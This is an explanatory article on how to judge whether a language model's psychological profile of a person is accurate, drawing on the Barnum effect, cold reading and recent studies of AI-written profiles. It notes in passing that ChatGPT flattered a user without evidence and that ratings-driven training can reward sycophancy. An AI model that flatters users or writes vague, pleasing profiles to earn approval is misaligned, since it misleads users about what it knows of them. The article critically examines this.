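# How to tell whether a language model's psychological profile of a person is accurate

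## What makes a psychological profile accurate, and what only makes it feel accurate

A psychological profile describes the traits, motives or likely behaviour of one person, called the target. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a profile from a target's posts, essays or conversations, and many targets like what they read. In October 2024, users shared a prompt that asked ChatGPT to tell them one thing about themselves that they might not know. Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, shared it with the words "love this", and TechRadar's *New ChatGPT prompt goes viral with Sam Altman’s approval* (2024) reported that many people found it very insightful.

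People find a description insightful even when everyone has received the same one. For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, and most rated it a good description of themselves. So a person's feeling that a profile is accurate doesn't show whether the model inferred anything about them.

### A profile taken apart

Suppose a woman has used a chatbot for some months. She has asked for lesson plans for the primary-school class she teaches, for a half-marathon training schedule, and for four successively gentler versions of an email to her landlord about a boiler that broke three weeks earlier. Now she asks the chatbot to describe her, and it writes:

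> You are harder on yourself than people realise. You combine creativity with precision in a way few people manage. You can be outgoing, but at times you need to withdraw. You teach young children and are training for a half-marathon. You are patient and nurturing. When you have a complaint, you put off raising it, and then you soften it so much that the other person could miss it.

She may well agree with every word, but for a different reason each time.

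The line about being hard on herself is a Barnum statement, one vague or common enough that most people accept it as a description of themselves. Forer's sketch had a near relation of it, "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", and 38 of the 39 students marked it true. The share of a population of whom a statement is true is its base rate. When the base rate is close to 100%, a model can be right without knowing anything about the target. Forer compared such statements to telling one vertebrate from another by its two eyes. Nearly every trait is present in nearly everyone to some degree, he argued, and individuals differ in the degree, which is just what the sentence about self-criticism leaves out. (Not every line of this kind works. Only 12 of the 39 accepted that some of their aspirations were "pretty unrealistic", so it is better to measure acceptance than to guess at it.)

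A language model can flatter someone by praising them for combining creativity with precision. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, tried the viral prompt and then looked up the notes that ChatGPT had saved about him. ChatGPT wrote that he had a natural ability to make tools "both technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful". The notes held little more than a list of his software projects, his public speaking and consulting, and the fact that he programmed in Python on a Mac. His tools may be robust, but the notes contained no evidence either way.

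No behaviour could contradict the statement "You can be outgoing, but at times you need to withdraw." The reader makes it fit by supplying her own meaning, for example by remembering a party she left early. Psychologists call this subjective validation. Marks (2024), in *Subjective validation*, defines it as a bias by which a person considers a statement correct if it has any personal meaning or significance to them.

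The sentence about teaching and running is an echo, meaning that it only repeats or rewords what the target has already told the model. Echoes are usually true, and they make the rest of a profile look well informed. They are also common in the notes a chatbot may work from. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved, taken from the histories of 80 volunteers. About 52% of the notes held psychological information, such as a wish or a fear. Measured by word overlap with the user's full history, which included earlier saved notes, 84% of the notes came directly from the user. The figure fell to 63% when the notes were compared with the user's own messages in the same conversation. When GPT-4o judged the notes instead, it rated 77% as stated outright or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported.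 One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. GPT-4o marked that note as weakly supported, although most people would think it was probably true.

Calling her "patient and nurturing" is a guess based on her occupation, and perhaps her sex. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a new acquaintance about a job in software engineering, a climbing trip and a cat that knocked over the coffee. The acquaintance then tells others that this person lives in a minimalist apartment, is probably single and enjoys indie rock. The paper sorts a model's claims about a user into four classes. Grounded claims restate what the user said, and reasonable claims go one common-sense step further. Stereotype claims substitute assumptions about a group for evidence about the individual, and fabricated claims have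 no basis at all. The paper counts stereotype and fabricated claims as over-inference, meaning they go beyond what the evidence supports. A stereotype claim counts even if it happens to be true of the user. This rule is sensible for finding out what a model has learned about this woman, because the model could have made the same guess about any of her colleagues. It would not suit someone who only wants to guess correctly, since guesses from occupation can beat chance.

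The remaining sentence, about complaints, is the profile's only inference about her. It draws on something she did, it would be false of many other people, and she never said it herself. It is also the sentence most likely to be wrong, because the chatbot has only seen her complain to one landlord about one boiler. A tenant who fears eviction may write gently to a landlord but bluntly to everyone else.

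### Prose, trait scores and predictions

Chatbots mostly write profiles as prose. Researchers more often have models produce trait scores, which are numbers on fixed scales, or predictions of what a person will answer or do. The pipeline in *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) combines all three. The model receives a person's answers to 20 personality items, writes a summary ("likely pessimistic and prone to worry"), and then predicts how the person would answer other questionnaires.

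Profiles written in prose are the most open to subjective validation. They seldom specify a degree, a date or a comparison group, so readers can look for an episode that fits, and a few accurate statements in a paragraph can make them overlook the wrong ones. Forer concluded that rating a sketch as a whole is more misleading than rating its statements one at a time. A score of 70 out of 100 for agreeableness is at least a specific claim, although few people would know from their own experience whether 70 is right.

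A prediction leaves the least room for a profile to feel accurate when it isn't, because someone can compare it with what happened, but its accuracy still needs a baseline. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model use each interview to answer survey questions as that person would. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the models reached 85% accuracy on a normalised scale, where 100% means matching participants' answers as well as the participants themselves did two weeks later. Models that received only demographic facts reached about 70%. The interviews therefore added about 15 points, far less than a reader who saw only the 85% would assume.

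### Traits, questionnaires and correlations

Most trait scores in this field measure the Big Five, the five traits most used in personality research. A short inventory in *Vital personality scores and healthy aging* illustrates each one. Someone high in openness has original ideas, and someone high in conscientiousness sticks with a task to the end. An extraverted person likes company, an agreeable person is kind to others, and a neurotic person gets nervous easily. A self-report is a person's own answers to a personality questionnaire. In the IPIP-50, a free and widely used questionnaire, people rate 50 statements, ten for each trait, on a five-point scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate".

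To compare a model's scores with self-reports, researchers use the correlation coefficient, *r*. For each person, take the distance of the model's score from the group average, in standard deviations, and do the same for the questionnaire score. Multiply the two distances, then average the products over everyone:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{\text{model},i}\; z_{\text{self-report},i}$$

The result is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight-line relation, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and −1 when the relation is perfect but one set falls as the other rises.

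A correlation is easier to interpret as a count. Suppose 200 people are split into a high and a low half on each measure. The count is how many of the 100 people the model places in the high half are also in the high half on the questionnaire. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, recommend estimating such counts by halving the correlation, multiplying by 100 and adding 50. This rule suits outcomes that really have two values, such as alive or dead. For continuous scores split at the middle, as here, they note that dividing the correlation by three instead of two gives a closer estimate.

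| Correlation | Two-valued outcome | Scores cut at the middle | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | A coin toss |
| 0.3 | 65 of 100 | about 60 of 100 | Slightly stronger than the link between sex and weight (0.26) |
| 0.6 | 80 of 100 | about 70 of 100 | Slightly weaker than the link between sex and height (0.67) |

A correlation of 0.3 beats guessing but still puts about 40 of every 100 people in the wrong half. Funder and Ozer argue against squaring the coefficient, as some writers do when they object that 0.3 "explains only 9%" of the variance. In their example, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The squared correlations with the payoff are 20% for the nickel and 80% for the dime, which makes the dime seem to matter four times as much even though it is worth only twice as much.

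Adding a constant to every score does not change the correlation coefficient, so a model that rated everybody 20 points too agreeable could still correlate perfectly with self-reports. A model that gave everybody the same scores would have no correlation with anything, even if people received them warmly, because the scores would not differ between people.

### What stands in for the truth

Nobody can measure a person's true personality directly, so researchers have to correlate a profile with some other measure. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), who compared chat-based trait scores with the IPIP-50 in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, acknowledge that this makes validation "inherently circular". Rau, Grosz and Back (2025), in *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions*, are more hopeful. Following the psychologist David Funder, they hold that there are facts about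 a person's traits, and that researchers can get closer to them by gathering as many imperfect criteria as they can.

*Capturing Behavior in Small Doses* notes that self-report is the usual criterion in studies of personality judgement. Self-reports are easy to collect, and people have more information about themselves than anyone else does. But Rau and colleagues point out that abstract items leave room for interpretation, and that people tend to choose answers that make them look good. Chatbot profiles can also repeat what people have said about themselves. If someone tells a chatbot that she is shy and then ticks "shy" on a questionnaire, the agreement between the profile and the questionnaire is not independent evidence that the profile is accurate.

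Reports by friends, partners or relatives avoid some of this, but they do not agree closely with self-reports. Across Czech, Estonian, Flemish and German samples, *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* puts the average correlation between the two at 0.32 to 0.47, depending on the country. The correlation was 0.56 for assertiveness, which is easy to see, and 0.32 for openness to other values. A model that correlates at 0.4 with self-reports therefore agrees with them about as well as people who know the target do. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* cites evidence that averaging the two kinds of report predicts behaviour better than using either alone.

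Behaviour would be a better criterion for many claims, but observing it is expensive and researchers rarely do. A cheaper method is to hold back facts from the judge. In the smartphone game that Rau and colleagues built, players watch a short video of a stranger and then guess specific things about that person, such as whether the stranger answered a particular trivia question correctly. Their guesses can be checked against the recording. The same method can work for a model if the held-back fact is not in its input.

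### Acceptance, fit and truth

The criterion a study needs depends on whether it is meant to test if the person described accepts the profile, if the profile fits that person better than it fits other people, or if its statements are true.

A person's acceptance of their profile is the easiest sign of accuracy to measure and the least informative. Matšenas and colleagues had 33 people hold 20 short chats with a language model and then complete a personality questionnaire. The participants rated the accuracy of both the model's scores and the questionnaire's at about 4 out of 5. Yet across the five traits, correlations between the two sets ranged from only 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. The sample is too small to estimate these correlations precisely, but people who accept two different scores for the same trait are not distinguishing finely between them.

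How well a profile fits someone depends on who else it is compared against. "Patient and nurturing" may fit the teacher better than it fits a random user of the chatbot, but no better than it fits the teacher in the next classroom. A decoy profile, which the model wrote for someone else, is therefore a useful control only if that person is similar enough to the teacher. The comparison must also exclude obvious giveaways, such as the half-marathon, that would identify her. Psychologists draw a related distinction between normative accuracy, knowing how a person resembles the average, and distinctive accuracy, knowing how the person differs from it, as in *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions*.

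A profile can fit its target better than any decoy and still contain several false statements, since it only has to be closer than the alternatives. A statement can also be true but worthless, as the one about self-criticism probably is. Some statements are too vague for anyone to check, but the one about complaints can be checked against what the teacher wrote to her phone company, her school and her bank. If she complained the same day and in plain words, the statement is false, even if she recognised herself in it.

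## Experiments in which people rate descriptions of themselves

The teacher who asked a chatbot to describe her could rate the description out of five, and the chatbot's maker could average her rating with other users' ratings. Shortly before his 1949 experiment, Forer met a night-club graphologist who relied on this kind of evidence. The graphologist offered to read Forer's handwriting and argued that graphology was scientific because clients confirmed the readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could do a reading blindfolded and get just as much confirmation.

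### One sketch for 39 students

Students in Forer's introductory psychology class had asked to take his personality test, the Diagnostic Interest Blank, which lists hobbies, reading matter, job duties, secret hopes and other features of one's ideal person. A week after they filled it in, each of the 39 students received a typed personality sketch with their own name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book. Because the class had a quiz that day, he could seat the students two places apart without arousing suspicion, and nobody saw a neighbour's copy.

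The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the test revealed personality and how well the sketch revealed their own basic characteristics. They also marked each statement in the sketch as true, false or impossible to tell. Sixteen students gave the sketch a 5, 18 gave it a 4, four gave it a 3 and one gave it a 2, for an average of 4.26. The test averaged 4.31, with only one mark below 4. Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had found something similar in their own sketch. Every student raised a hand, and the class burst out laughing.

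On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. (The counts for the separate statements add up to slightly less, an average of 10.0.) Acceptance varied a great deal from one statement to another:

| Statement, shortened | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| You tend to criticise yourself | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| You sometimes doubt your decisions | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| You like some variety and dislike restrictions | 37 | 1 | 1 |
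| You are controlled outside, insecure inside | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| You have learned not to be too frank | 35 | 2 | 2 |
| You think independently and want proof | 34 | 3 | 2 |
| You are sometimes sociable, sometimes reserved | 34 | 1 | 4 |
| You can make up for your weaknesses | 31 | 0 | 8 |
| You need others to like and admire you | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| Security is one of your major goals | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| You have a lot of unused capacity | 23 | 1 | 15 |
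| You have had problems with sexual adjustment | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Some of your aspirations are unrealistic | 12 | 9 | 18 |

When students didn't accept a statement, they were more likely to be unsure about it than to reject it. Only 40 of their 507 judgements were "false". Even for the statement about unrealistic aspirations, which they accepted least often of the 13, they answered "can't tell" twice as often as they rejected it. A researcher who counted only outright rejections as errors would conclude that the sketch was about 92% accurate.

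Students who accepted more statements tended to give the sketch a higher mark, but their marks for the test had no significant relationship to the number of statements they accepted. The harshest critic in the class accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that people need only a minimum of agreement before they approve of a whole instrument. His evidence is a bit weaker than it looks, because 38 of the 39 marks for the test were either 4 or 5, which left too little variation to show a strong correlation. But the harshest critic did make the error Forer described. A chatbot user might make it too, by concluding that a model understands people because some of its profile is right.

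Three weeks later, Forer asked the 32 students present to write down their ratings from memory. By then they all knew about the trick. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5, eight remembered giving a lower mark, and nobody remembered giving a higher one. He thought they were protecting their self-esteem. Whatever the reason, it is safer to collect ratings before people learn how a study worked.

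The basic result also holds in far larger groups. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* describes a fake online test that 2,269 psychology undergraduates took before their first course on measurement. Of these students, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists.

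Forer showed that a description can earn high marks without containing any information about the individual. He gave every student the same sketch, so his experiment couldn't show how much a real inference adds to those marks. Sketches that a psychologist had written for each student individually might have averaged 4.9 or 3.5.

### What raises acceptance

*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed the experiments from the next 35 years. Most used the same procedure, in which people take a test, wait, receive a profile supposedly based on it, and rate the profile's accuracy.

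People usually rate a profile as more accurate when they are told it was written for them. In 1972, Snyder and Larson told one group of students that a general description had been worked out specifically for them, and told another group that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate. Several later experiments found the same difference. Two others found no significant difference, although their results were mostly in the same direction.

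In most experiments that compared flattering and unflattering profiles, people accepted the flattering ones more readily. Dickson and Kelly report one exception, a 1973 experiment in which Dmitruk, Collins and Clinger had judges score students' comments instead of asking the students for ratings. When later researchers repeated the experiment with direct ratings, they found the usual preference for flattering profiles.

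Vanity could explain why people accept flattering statements about themselves more often than unflattering ones, but so could base rates. Changing a statement from flattering to unflattering usually also changes its base rate, the share of people it is true of. "You generally keep your promises" is true of more people than "You often break your promises", so even an honest group would accept the first more often. Snyder and Shenkel raised this problem in 1976, and it applies equally to the newer experiments with AI.

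Other features of the procedure seem to matter little. Profiles that supposedly came from a projective test, in which people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots, got slightly higher ratings than profiles from ordinary questionnaires, but the trend was weak. When Collins, Dmitruk and Ranney credited profiles to a satirical personality test, ratings averaged 3.84, compared with 4.06 for profiles credited to a valid test.

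Computers made no clear difference to acceptance either. Snyder and Larson gave some students a computer printout and others a handwritten profile, and found no significant difference. Orpen and Jamotte (1975) found none when they named a computer, a psychologist or a fellow student as the analyst. O'Dell (1972) used printouts for every participant's profile, real or fake, so that experiment can't show whether the computer had any effect.

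People accepted unfavourable profiles more readily from a tester of high status, but status made no difference for other profiles. In Snyder and Larson's experiment, profiles from a graduate student and from a clinical psychologist both received an average rating of 4.6. In 1963, Ulrich and colleagues had students test their own friends, and 75% of the friends rated their profile as good or excellent, although they knew that the tester was inexperienced. Baillargeon and Danis (1984) expected people to accept unfavourable profiles more readily from a computer as well, but found no evidence that they did.

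These null results deserve some caution because the groups often had only 20 to 30 people each. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference must be about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiments could easily have missed smaller effects of the computer or the tester. Nearly all the participants were also students, and the printouts used in 1972 weren't interactive, whereas a language model can hold a conversation.

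People are clearly more likely to accept a description of themselves when they believe it is "for them" and when it is complimentary. A chatbot's profile meets the first condition because the user has asked for a description of herself, and it often meets the second.

### Whether people are gullible

Forer called his paper a demonstration of gullibility. Dickson and Kelly think that much of the later literature exaggerated how gullible people are. People accept many Barnum statements because the statements fit them and they have nothing else to compare the statements with. For example, almost everyone agrees that they tend to criticise themselves, since almost everyone does, but few would agree that they have one brown eye and one grey one.

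Put this way, the disagreement is smaller than it first seems. Forer did not think his students were wrong to mark the statement about self-criticism as true. He accused them of making a logical error when they approved of the test on so little evidence. A person can judge every statement correctly and still be wrong about where the statements came from.

There is some evidence, though, that people also misjudge how well a description fits them compared with others. Ziv and Nevenhaus in 1972, and Hampson and colleagues in 1978, asked people to rate how true the same description was of themselves and of people in general. On average, they rated it as truer of themselves. A description given to everyone in a typical group can't be truer of each of them than of people in general, so some participants must have overestimated how well it fitted them or underestimated how well it fitted others.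 Marks and Kammann reported in 1980 that students would accept even specific, inaccurate feedback, though they didn't rate it very highly. But Dana and Fouke found in 1979 that people often had no trouble telling true from false feedback when it was specific.

Greene (1977) thought that researchers had been asking the wrong question, because people can call a description accurate without claiming that it is special to them. So Greene asked students both whether a general description was accurate and whether it described them as a unique person. They rated it as accurate but not as a description of their unique personality, and they recognised that it could apply equally well to their classmates.

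Harris and Greene (1984) compared three kinds of feedback. Real feedback came from students' scores on the California Psychological Inventory, a personality questionnaire. Inaccurate feedback reversed those scores, and generic feedback consisted of Barnum statements. The students rated the generic feedback as more accurate than the real feedback, but less individual.

This is probably the most useful result in the older literature for evaluating a language model. A developer who asked only about accuracy would have concluded that the generic profiles were better than the real ones. Asking about individuality reverses the order, but it doesn't solve the problem, because students also rated the inaccurate feedback as more individual than the generic feedback. The inaccurate feedback used reversed scores, which are just as specific as real ones, so a profile can seem individual because it makes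 definite claims, even if they are wrong.

Dickson and Kelly suggest a way to reconcile Greene's results with the earlier ones. People can tell accuracy from uniqueness when asked about both, but the question itself may prompt them to notice the difference. Many people who received Barnum profiles praised the test without being asked, which suggests they weren't making the distinction on their own. A chatbot user who has just read her profile is in the same position, because nobody has asked her whether it would also fit her colleagues.

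### Fictitious predictions credited to AI

Researchers have since repeated parts of this work with an algorithm as the supposed author. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, participants answered dummy personality questions and all received the same vague report, supposedly produced by an algorithm. On average, they rated its accuracy 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9. The experimenters used the report to make the fictitious algorithm credible before it recommended political candidates and people to date, not to measure how much attributing the report to an algorithm contributed to the rating.

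*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) compared different supposed sources. Of 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, 238 remained after those who gave incomplete answers or failed attention checks were excluded. Participants gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test modelled on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, and played an investment game in which they divided a virtual $10,000 among high-, medium- and low-risk investments over ten rounds.

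Each participant then read three predictions about their future investing, in random order. One supposedly came from astrology, one from their personality type and one from an AI that had analysed their behaviour. In fact, Lee had prepared all of them in advance. A random half of the participants received favourable predictions, which described them as rational investors with good control of their emotions and forecast above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Participants rated each prediction on a scale from 1 to 7 for validity, personalisation, reliability and usefulness. The averages below combine all three supposed sources:

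| Rating | Favourable prediction | Unfavourable prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 | 1.19 |
| Personalisation | 5.18 | 3.70 | 1.48 |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 | 0.75 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 | 0.73 |

The difference in validity is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is substantial. Lee also uses estimates from a statistical model to express the effects as percentages. Favourable predictions seemed 36% more valid, 42% more personalised, 27% more reliable and 22% more useful. It is better to ignore these percentages, because they depend on the arbitrary choice to number the scale from 1 to 7. If it had run from 0 to 6, the same answers would have made favourable predictions seem 48% more valid.

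*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) used the same experiment to compare the sources. Participants rated the astrological predictions 0.66 points lower for validity than the AI predictions, a gap about half as large as the one between positive and negative predictions. Their ratings of the personality test predictions differed from those of the AI predictions by an estimated 0.07 points, which was not statistically significant.

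The paper claims that people generally found fictitious AI predictions convincing, but the estimated validity rating it relies on, 5.10 out of 7, applies only to those who received a favourable prediction. Those who received an unfavourable one gave average ratings below the midpoint of the scale on all four measures, so they did not simply believe whatever the AI had supposedly predicted.

Lee and colleagues also describe belief in AI predictions as a kind of "rational superstition", partly because people who believed the astrological prediction tended to believe the AI one. That correlation may simply reflect the predictions' similar wording. In the printed examples, the three versions open differently, with lines about the Moon and Saturn, Myers-Briggs profiles or a "digital echo", and then continue with almost exactly the same sentences. Someone who invests cautiously would have good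 reason to rate all three favourable versions highly, whatever they thought of astrology.

Other evidence for the superstition account avoids this problem. People with stronger paranormal beliefs gave the AI predictions higher ratings, by 0.02 points for each point on a belief scale where scores in this sample ran from 15 to 95, or about 0.4 points per standard deviation. A more analytic thinking style did not lower perceived validity. Its estimated effect was a slight increase, too small to distinguish from zero.

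Forer's sketch included traits that most people have, such as being somewhat self-critical, but these predictions used opposites, "rational investor" and "impulsive investor", and neither fits nearly everyone. People may have rated the favourable predictions higher because they like praise, or because the sample contained more careful investors than impulsive ones. Lee calls the predictions "demonstrably false", but a prediction written in advance is only unfounded and could still be true of many of the people who read it.

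The experiment shows that people will give fairly high ratings to an AI prediction that contains no information about them, as long as it is favourable, but it does not show how they would rate one based on their own data. A natural next step would be to give some people profiles that a current language model wrote from their data, give others sham profiles, and tell both groups that an AI wrote them. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

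### Ratings of real AI profiles

Recent studies have mostly asked people to rate profiles that a model based on their own data, and the ratings are high. In one study, reported by the Jerusalem Post, participants recorded their stream of consciousness for 48 hours and ChatGPT turned the recordings into personal narratives. About 96% of participants rated their narrative as completely or mostly accurate. But a narrative based on someone's recorded thoughts can be accurate just by repeating them.

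In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that extracts facts from a person's ChatGPT history and then draws conclusions that go beyond those facts. Eighteen regular users explored the results and rated about a dozen inferences each, 215 in total. They gave 77% of these a 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy, and another 7% a neutral 3.

Participants had picked half of the inferences, choosing the one that stood out to them in each of six categories. The tool added the most sensitive remaining inference from each category. The 77% could therefore be higher or lower than the figure for everything the tool inferred, since an inference may have stood out because it was strikingly right or because it was absurd. The set also had no sham inferences. If each participant had unknowingly rated a few inferences drawn from a stranger's history, the researchers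 could have seen how much of the 77% depended on the participant's own data.

The inferences that people rejected are more informative. They show that people could recognize a wrong inference when it was specific and they knew the facts. One participant had pasted a job description into ChatGPT while applying for the job, and the tool attributed a detail in it to the applicant. Another found that the tool had given them a different name. A third had made a single request, which the tool described as a lasting habit.

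Matšenas and colleagues had people rate trait scores, which leave less room for vague wording. Their 33 participants answered 20 open questions in short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The questions were about behaviour, such as how they had handled a recent mistake, and did not mention any trait. A second model then read each participant's 20 transcripts and scored the person on each of the Big Five traits. After the chats, participants completed the IPIP-50 questionnaire, rated the accuracy of the scores from both methods, and then saw the full results side by side.

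The participants filled in the IPIP-50 before they had seen a profile, so the model's scores could not have influenced their answers. Delaney and Woodyard showed in 1974 that people who had read an astrological profile describing them as dominant later rated themselves as more dominant on a questionnaire. But everyone did the chats before the IPIP-50, and twenty conversations about their own mistakes, favours and weekly tasks may well have affected their answers, and may have left them too tired to answer carefully. The researchers could have checked for these effects by having half of the participants start with the questionnaire.

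Participants rated both methods at about 4 out of 5, although the two methods' personality scores agreed only moderately. With only 33 participants, the correlations are very uncertain. The lowest was 0.38, for agreeableness (95% confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.64), and the highest was 0.58, for extraversion (about 0.30 to 0.77). The methods might agree quite well about agreeableness or hardly at all, and we can't tell which from the participants' ratings.

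This study also had no sham profile. The researchers could have shown some participants another person's scores, or the group's average scores, as if they were their own. Participants who considered the questionnaire scores accurate also tended to consider the chat scores accurate. This could be because both methods worked well for some people and badly for others, or because some people give more generous ratings.

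Matšenas and colleagues describe the two methods as "statistically equivalent" for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism because the average scores did not differ significantly. That doesn't show equivalence, because a non-significant result in a small sample is usually compatible with a sizeable difference as well as with none. To establish equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say five points out of 100, and then show that the data rule out anything larger. Matšenas and colleagues acknowledge that the result for conscientiousness (*p* = 0.084) may reflect the small sample.

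Even a proper test of equivalence would have shown only that neither method gives higher scores on average. Suppose the questionnaire scores three people at 30, 50 and 70 for openness, and the model scores them at 70, 50 and 30. The averages are identical, but the model has ranked the least open person as the most open. The modest correlations are therefore better evidence than the similar averages of whether the model can tell people apart.

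The claim that participants found both methods equally accurate has the same weakness, since it also relies on differences that were not significant. Ratings of the chat scores varied more from person to person than ratings of the questionnaire scores, especially for conscientiousness and extraversion. Perhaps the model was noticeably wrong about some participants, which an average rating of 4 can hide.

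### How much a high rating is worth

A rough calculation shows how little a single high rating can add. In Forer's class, 34 of the 39 students, or 87%, gave the sketch a 4 or 5. Suppose that a profile based on real inference would do better and earn a 4 or 5 from 96% of readers. Someone who is undecided about whether a model infers anything, and puts the probability at 50%, now hears that one reader gave its profile a 4 or 5. By Bayes' rule, the probability becomes

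$$\frac{0.96 \times 0.5}{0.96 \times 0.5 + 0.87 \times 0.5} \approx 0.52$$

so the rating has moved it by about two percentage points.

A low rating would shift the probability that the profile is real further, from 50% to about 24%, because on these assumptions only 4% of readers would give a real profile a low rating, compared with 13% for a generic one. But this assumes that the two profiles are equally flattering. Lee's experiment suggests that readers can rate a profile low just because it is unflattering.

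Collecting thousands of ratings doesn't help much either. A large sample could establish that 96% of users like their profiles, but we can't interpret that figure without knowing how many would have liked a generic profile of the same tone and length. That number depends on the statements, the readers and the question, so we can't use the result from Forer's class. The only way to find it is to give similar readers a generic profile and ask them the same question.

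If people rate real feedback as less accurate than generic feedback, as Harris and Greene found, then a high rating is slight evidence against real inference. A developer who kept whichever version of a model earned the best ratings could end up with one that writes pleasant generalities. Dickson and Kelly saw the same danger for clinicians, whose clients may reward them more for vague interpretations than for specific ones. Lee compares this to sycophancy in language models, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which training on human feedback can encourage.

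Ratings are more useful when the reader judges one specific statement at a time and knows the facts. The job applicant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues could reject a detail from the job description because it was specific enough to check. A reader who is told that she has "a great need for other people to like and admire" her has no comparable fact to check, so a rating of 5 mostly shows that she didn't mind the description.

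## Cold reading and reports of chatbots that seem to know their users

Forer's students each got a sheet of paper that couldn't react to them, but people who visit a fortune-teller or ask a chatbot about themselves have a conversation. In cold reading, a performer uses likely guesses, visible cues and a stranger's own reactions to appear to know them. Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading* quotes an account that traces the term to mediums' slang, from 1924 or earlier, for a customer who "walks in 'cold'", unknown to the medium.

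In *Cold Reading*, the psychologist Ray Hyman (1977) describes the technique from experience. He read palms as a teenager to earn extra money, and after a few years he believed in palmistry. Then a professional mentalist suggested that he tell some clients the opposite of what their palms indicated. Those readings were just as successful.

### How a cold reading works

Cold readers who use the simplest method start with a stock speech. They assume that people are more alike than different, that the same events trouble most lives, and that clients usually come about love, money or health. Hyman and his students looked for the best mixture of statements by collecting ones that at least 80% of Harvard students accepted as true of themselves. The most convincing sketches were about 75% flattering statements that seemed specific and about 25% unflattering ones that seemed common. The unflattering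 statements apparently made the rest more believable.

A better reader then looks at the client. Hyman retells a story from the magician John Mulholland about a woman of around thirty who visited a reader in the 1930s. She wore expensive jewellery, a wedding band, a cheap black dress and shoes of a type advertised for foot trouble. The reader decided that her husband had recently died, that he had left her without money, and that she now worked on her feet. Most of his female customers came about love or money, so he guessed that another man had proposed and that she felt guilty about remarrying so soon. He told her to go ahead. According to Mulholland, he was right about everything, but magicians have little reason to repeat stories about readings that failed.

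This reader did infer something about the woman, using evidence and knowledge of what such evidence usually means. Hyman recommends studying polls and surveys to gain this kind of knowledge. A reader who knows a client's region, education and parents' religion can often predict how the client votes.

A reading can seem personal even when it is based only on someone's sex and approximate age. *The cold reading technique* (Dutton, 1988) describes a nightclub act in which an assistant moved through the audience while the performer was blindfolded. If the assistant announced "a young lady", the performer knew that she was between 20 and 30, while "a very nice lady" meant 55 or over. He had memorised speeches for six groups, divided by sex and age, and many people thought the speech they heard was a personal message.

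After the opening, the reader uses the client's reactions to guide the reading. Hyman advises starting with broad kinds of problem and watching the client's eyes and movements for signs that a guess is right. The reader can also "fish" by phrasing a guess as a question and later presenting the client's answer as an insight.

Dutton spent months studying a medium, whom he calls Betty, who took calls on a national radio programme. She couldn't see her callers, so any listener had the same information about them as she did. A caller named Maureen asked whether Betty could hear anything from her mother. A listener could guess from Maureen's voice and those few words that she was over 55, in a good mood and perhaps Irish. Betty described a smiling lady. Maureen asked whether her aunt, father and brother were there too, and Betty confirmed that each was, then brought up a donkey cart, which someone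 of Maureen's age and background might well remember.

Next, Betty described a row of red-brick houses, and Maureen was silent. Betty told her firmly that Maureen had not lived there. Maureen agreed, which made the miss sound like a hit. Betty then attributed the houses to "a dear friend" and changed the subject. Later, Maureen asked about her "prickly" mother-in-law. Betty replied that the woman had been a little discontented, and Maureen was amazed that Betty knew.

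The client supplies much of a reading's meaning. Betty might tell a young woman only that she saw an open suitcase, and leave the caller to think of a trip she had taken, planned or considered. Hyman's most important advice is to tell clients in advance that they may have to interpret the reading in terms of their own lives. If a statement doesn't fit, the cold reader can then blame the client for not understanding it.

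People can even find meaning in random answers. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had people describe a serious problem and then ask a counsellor in the next room yes-or-no questions about it. The counsellor's answers came from a table of random numbers, but the typical participant believed that the counsellor had understood the problem and was giving sound advice. Hyman attributes this to ordinary listening rather than stupidity. Listeners always have to fill in what a speaker leaves out, and cold reading exploits that habit.

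Clients may also forget how much they contributed. Hyman watched one woman talk for about three-quarters of a tea-leaf reading, and afterwards she insisted that she hadn't said a word.

### Facts gathered beforehand

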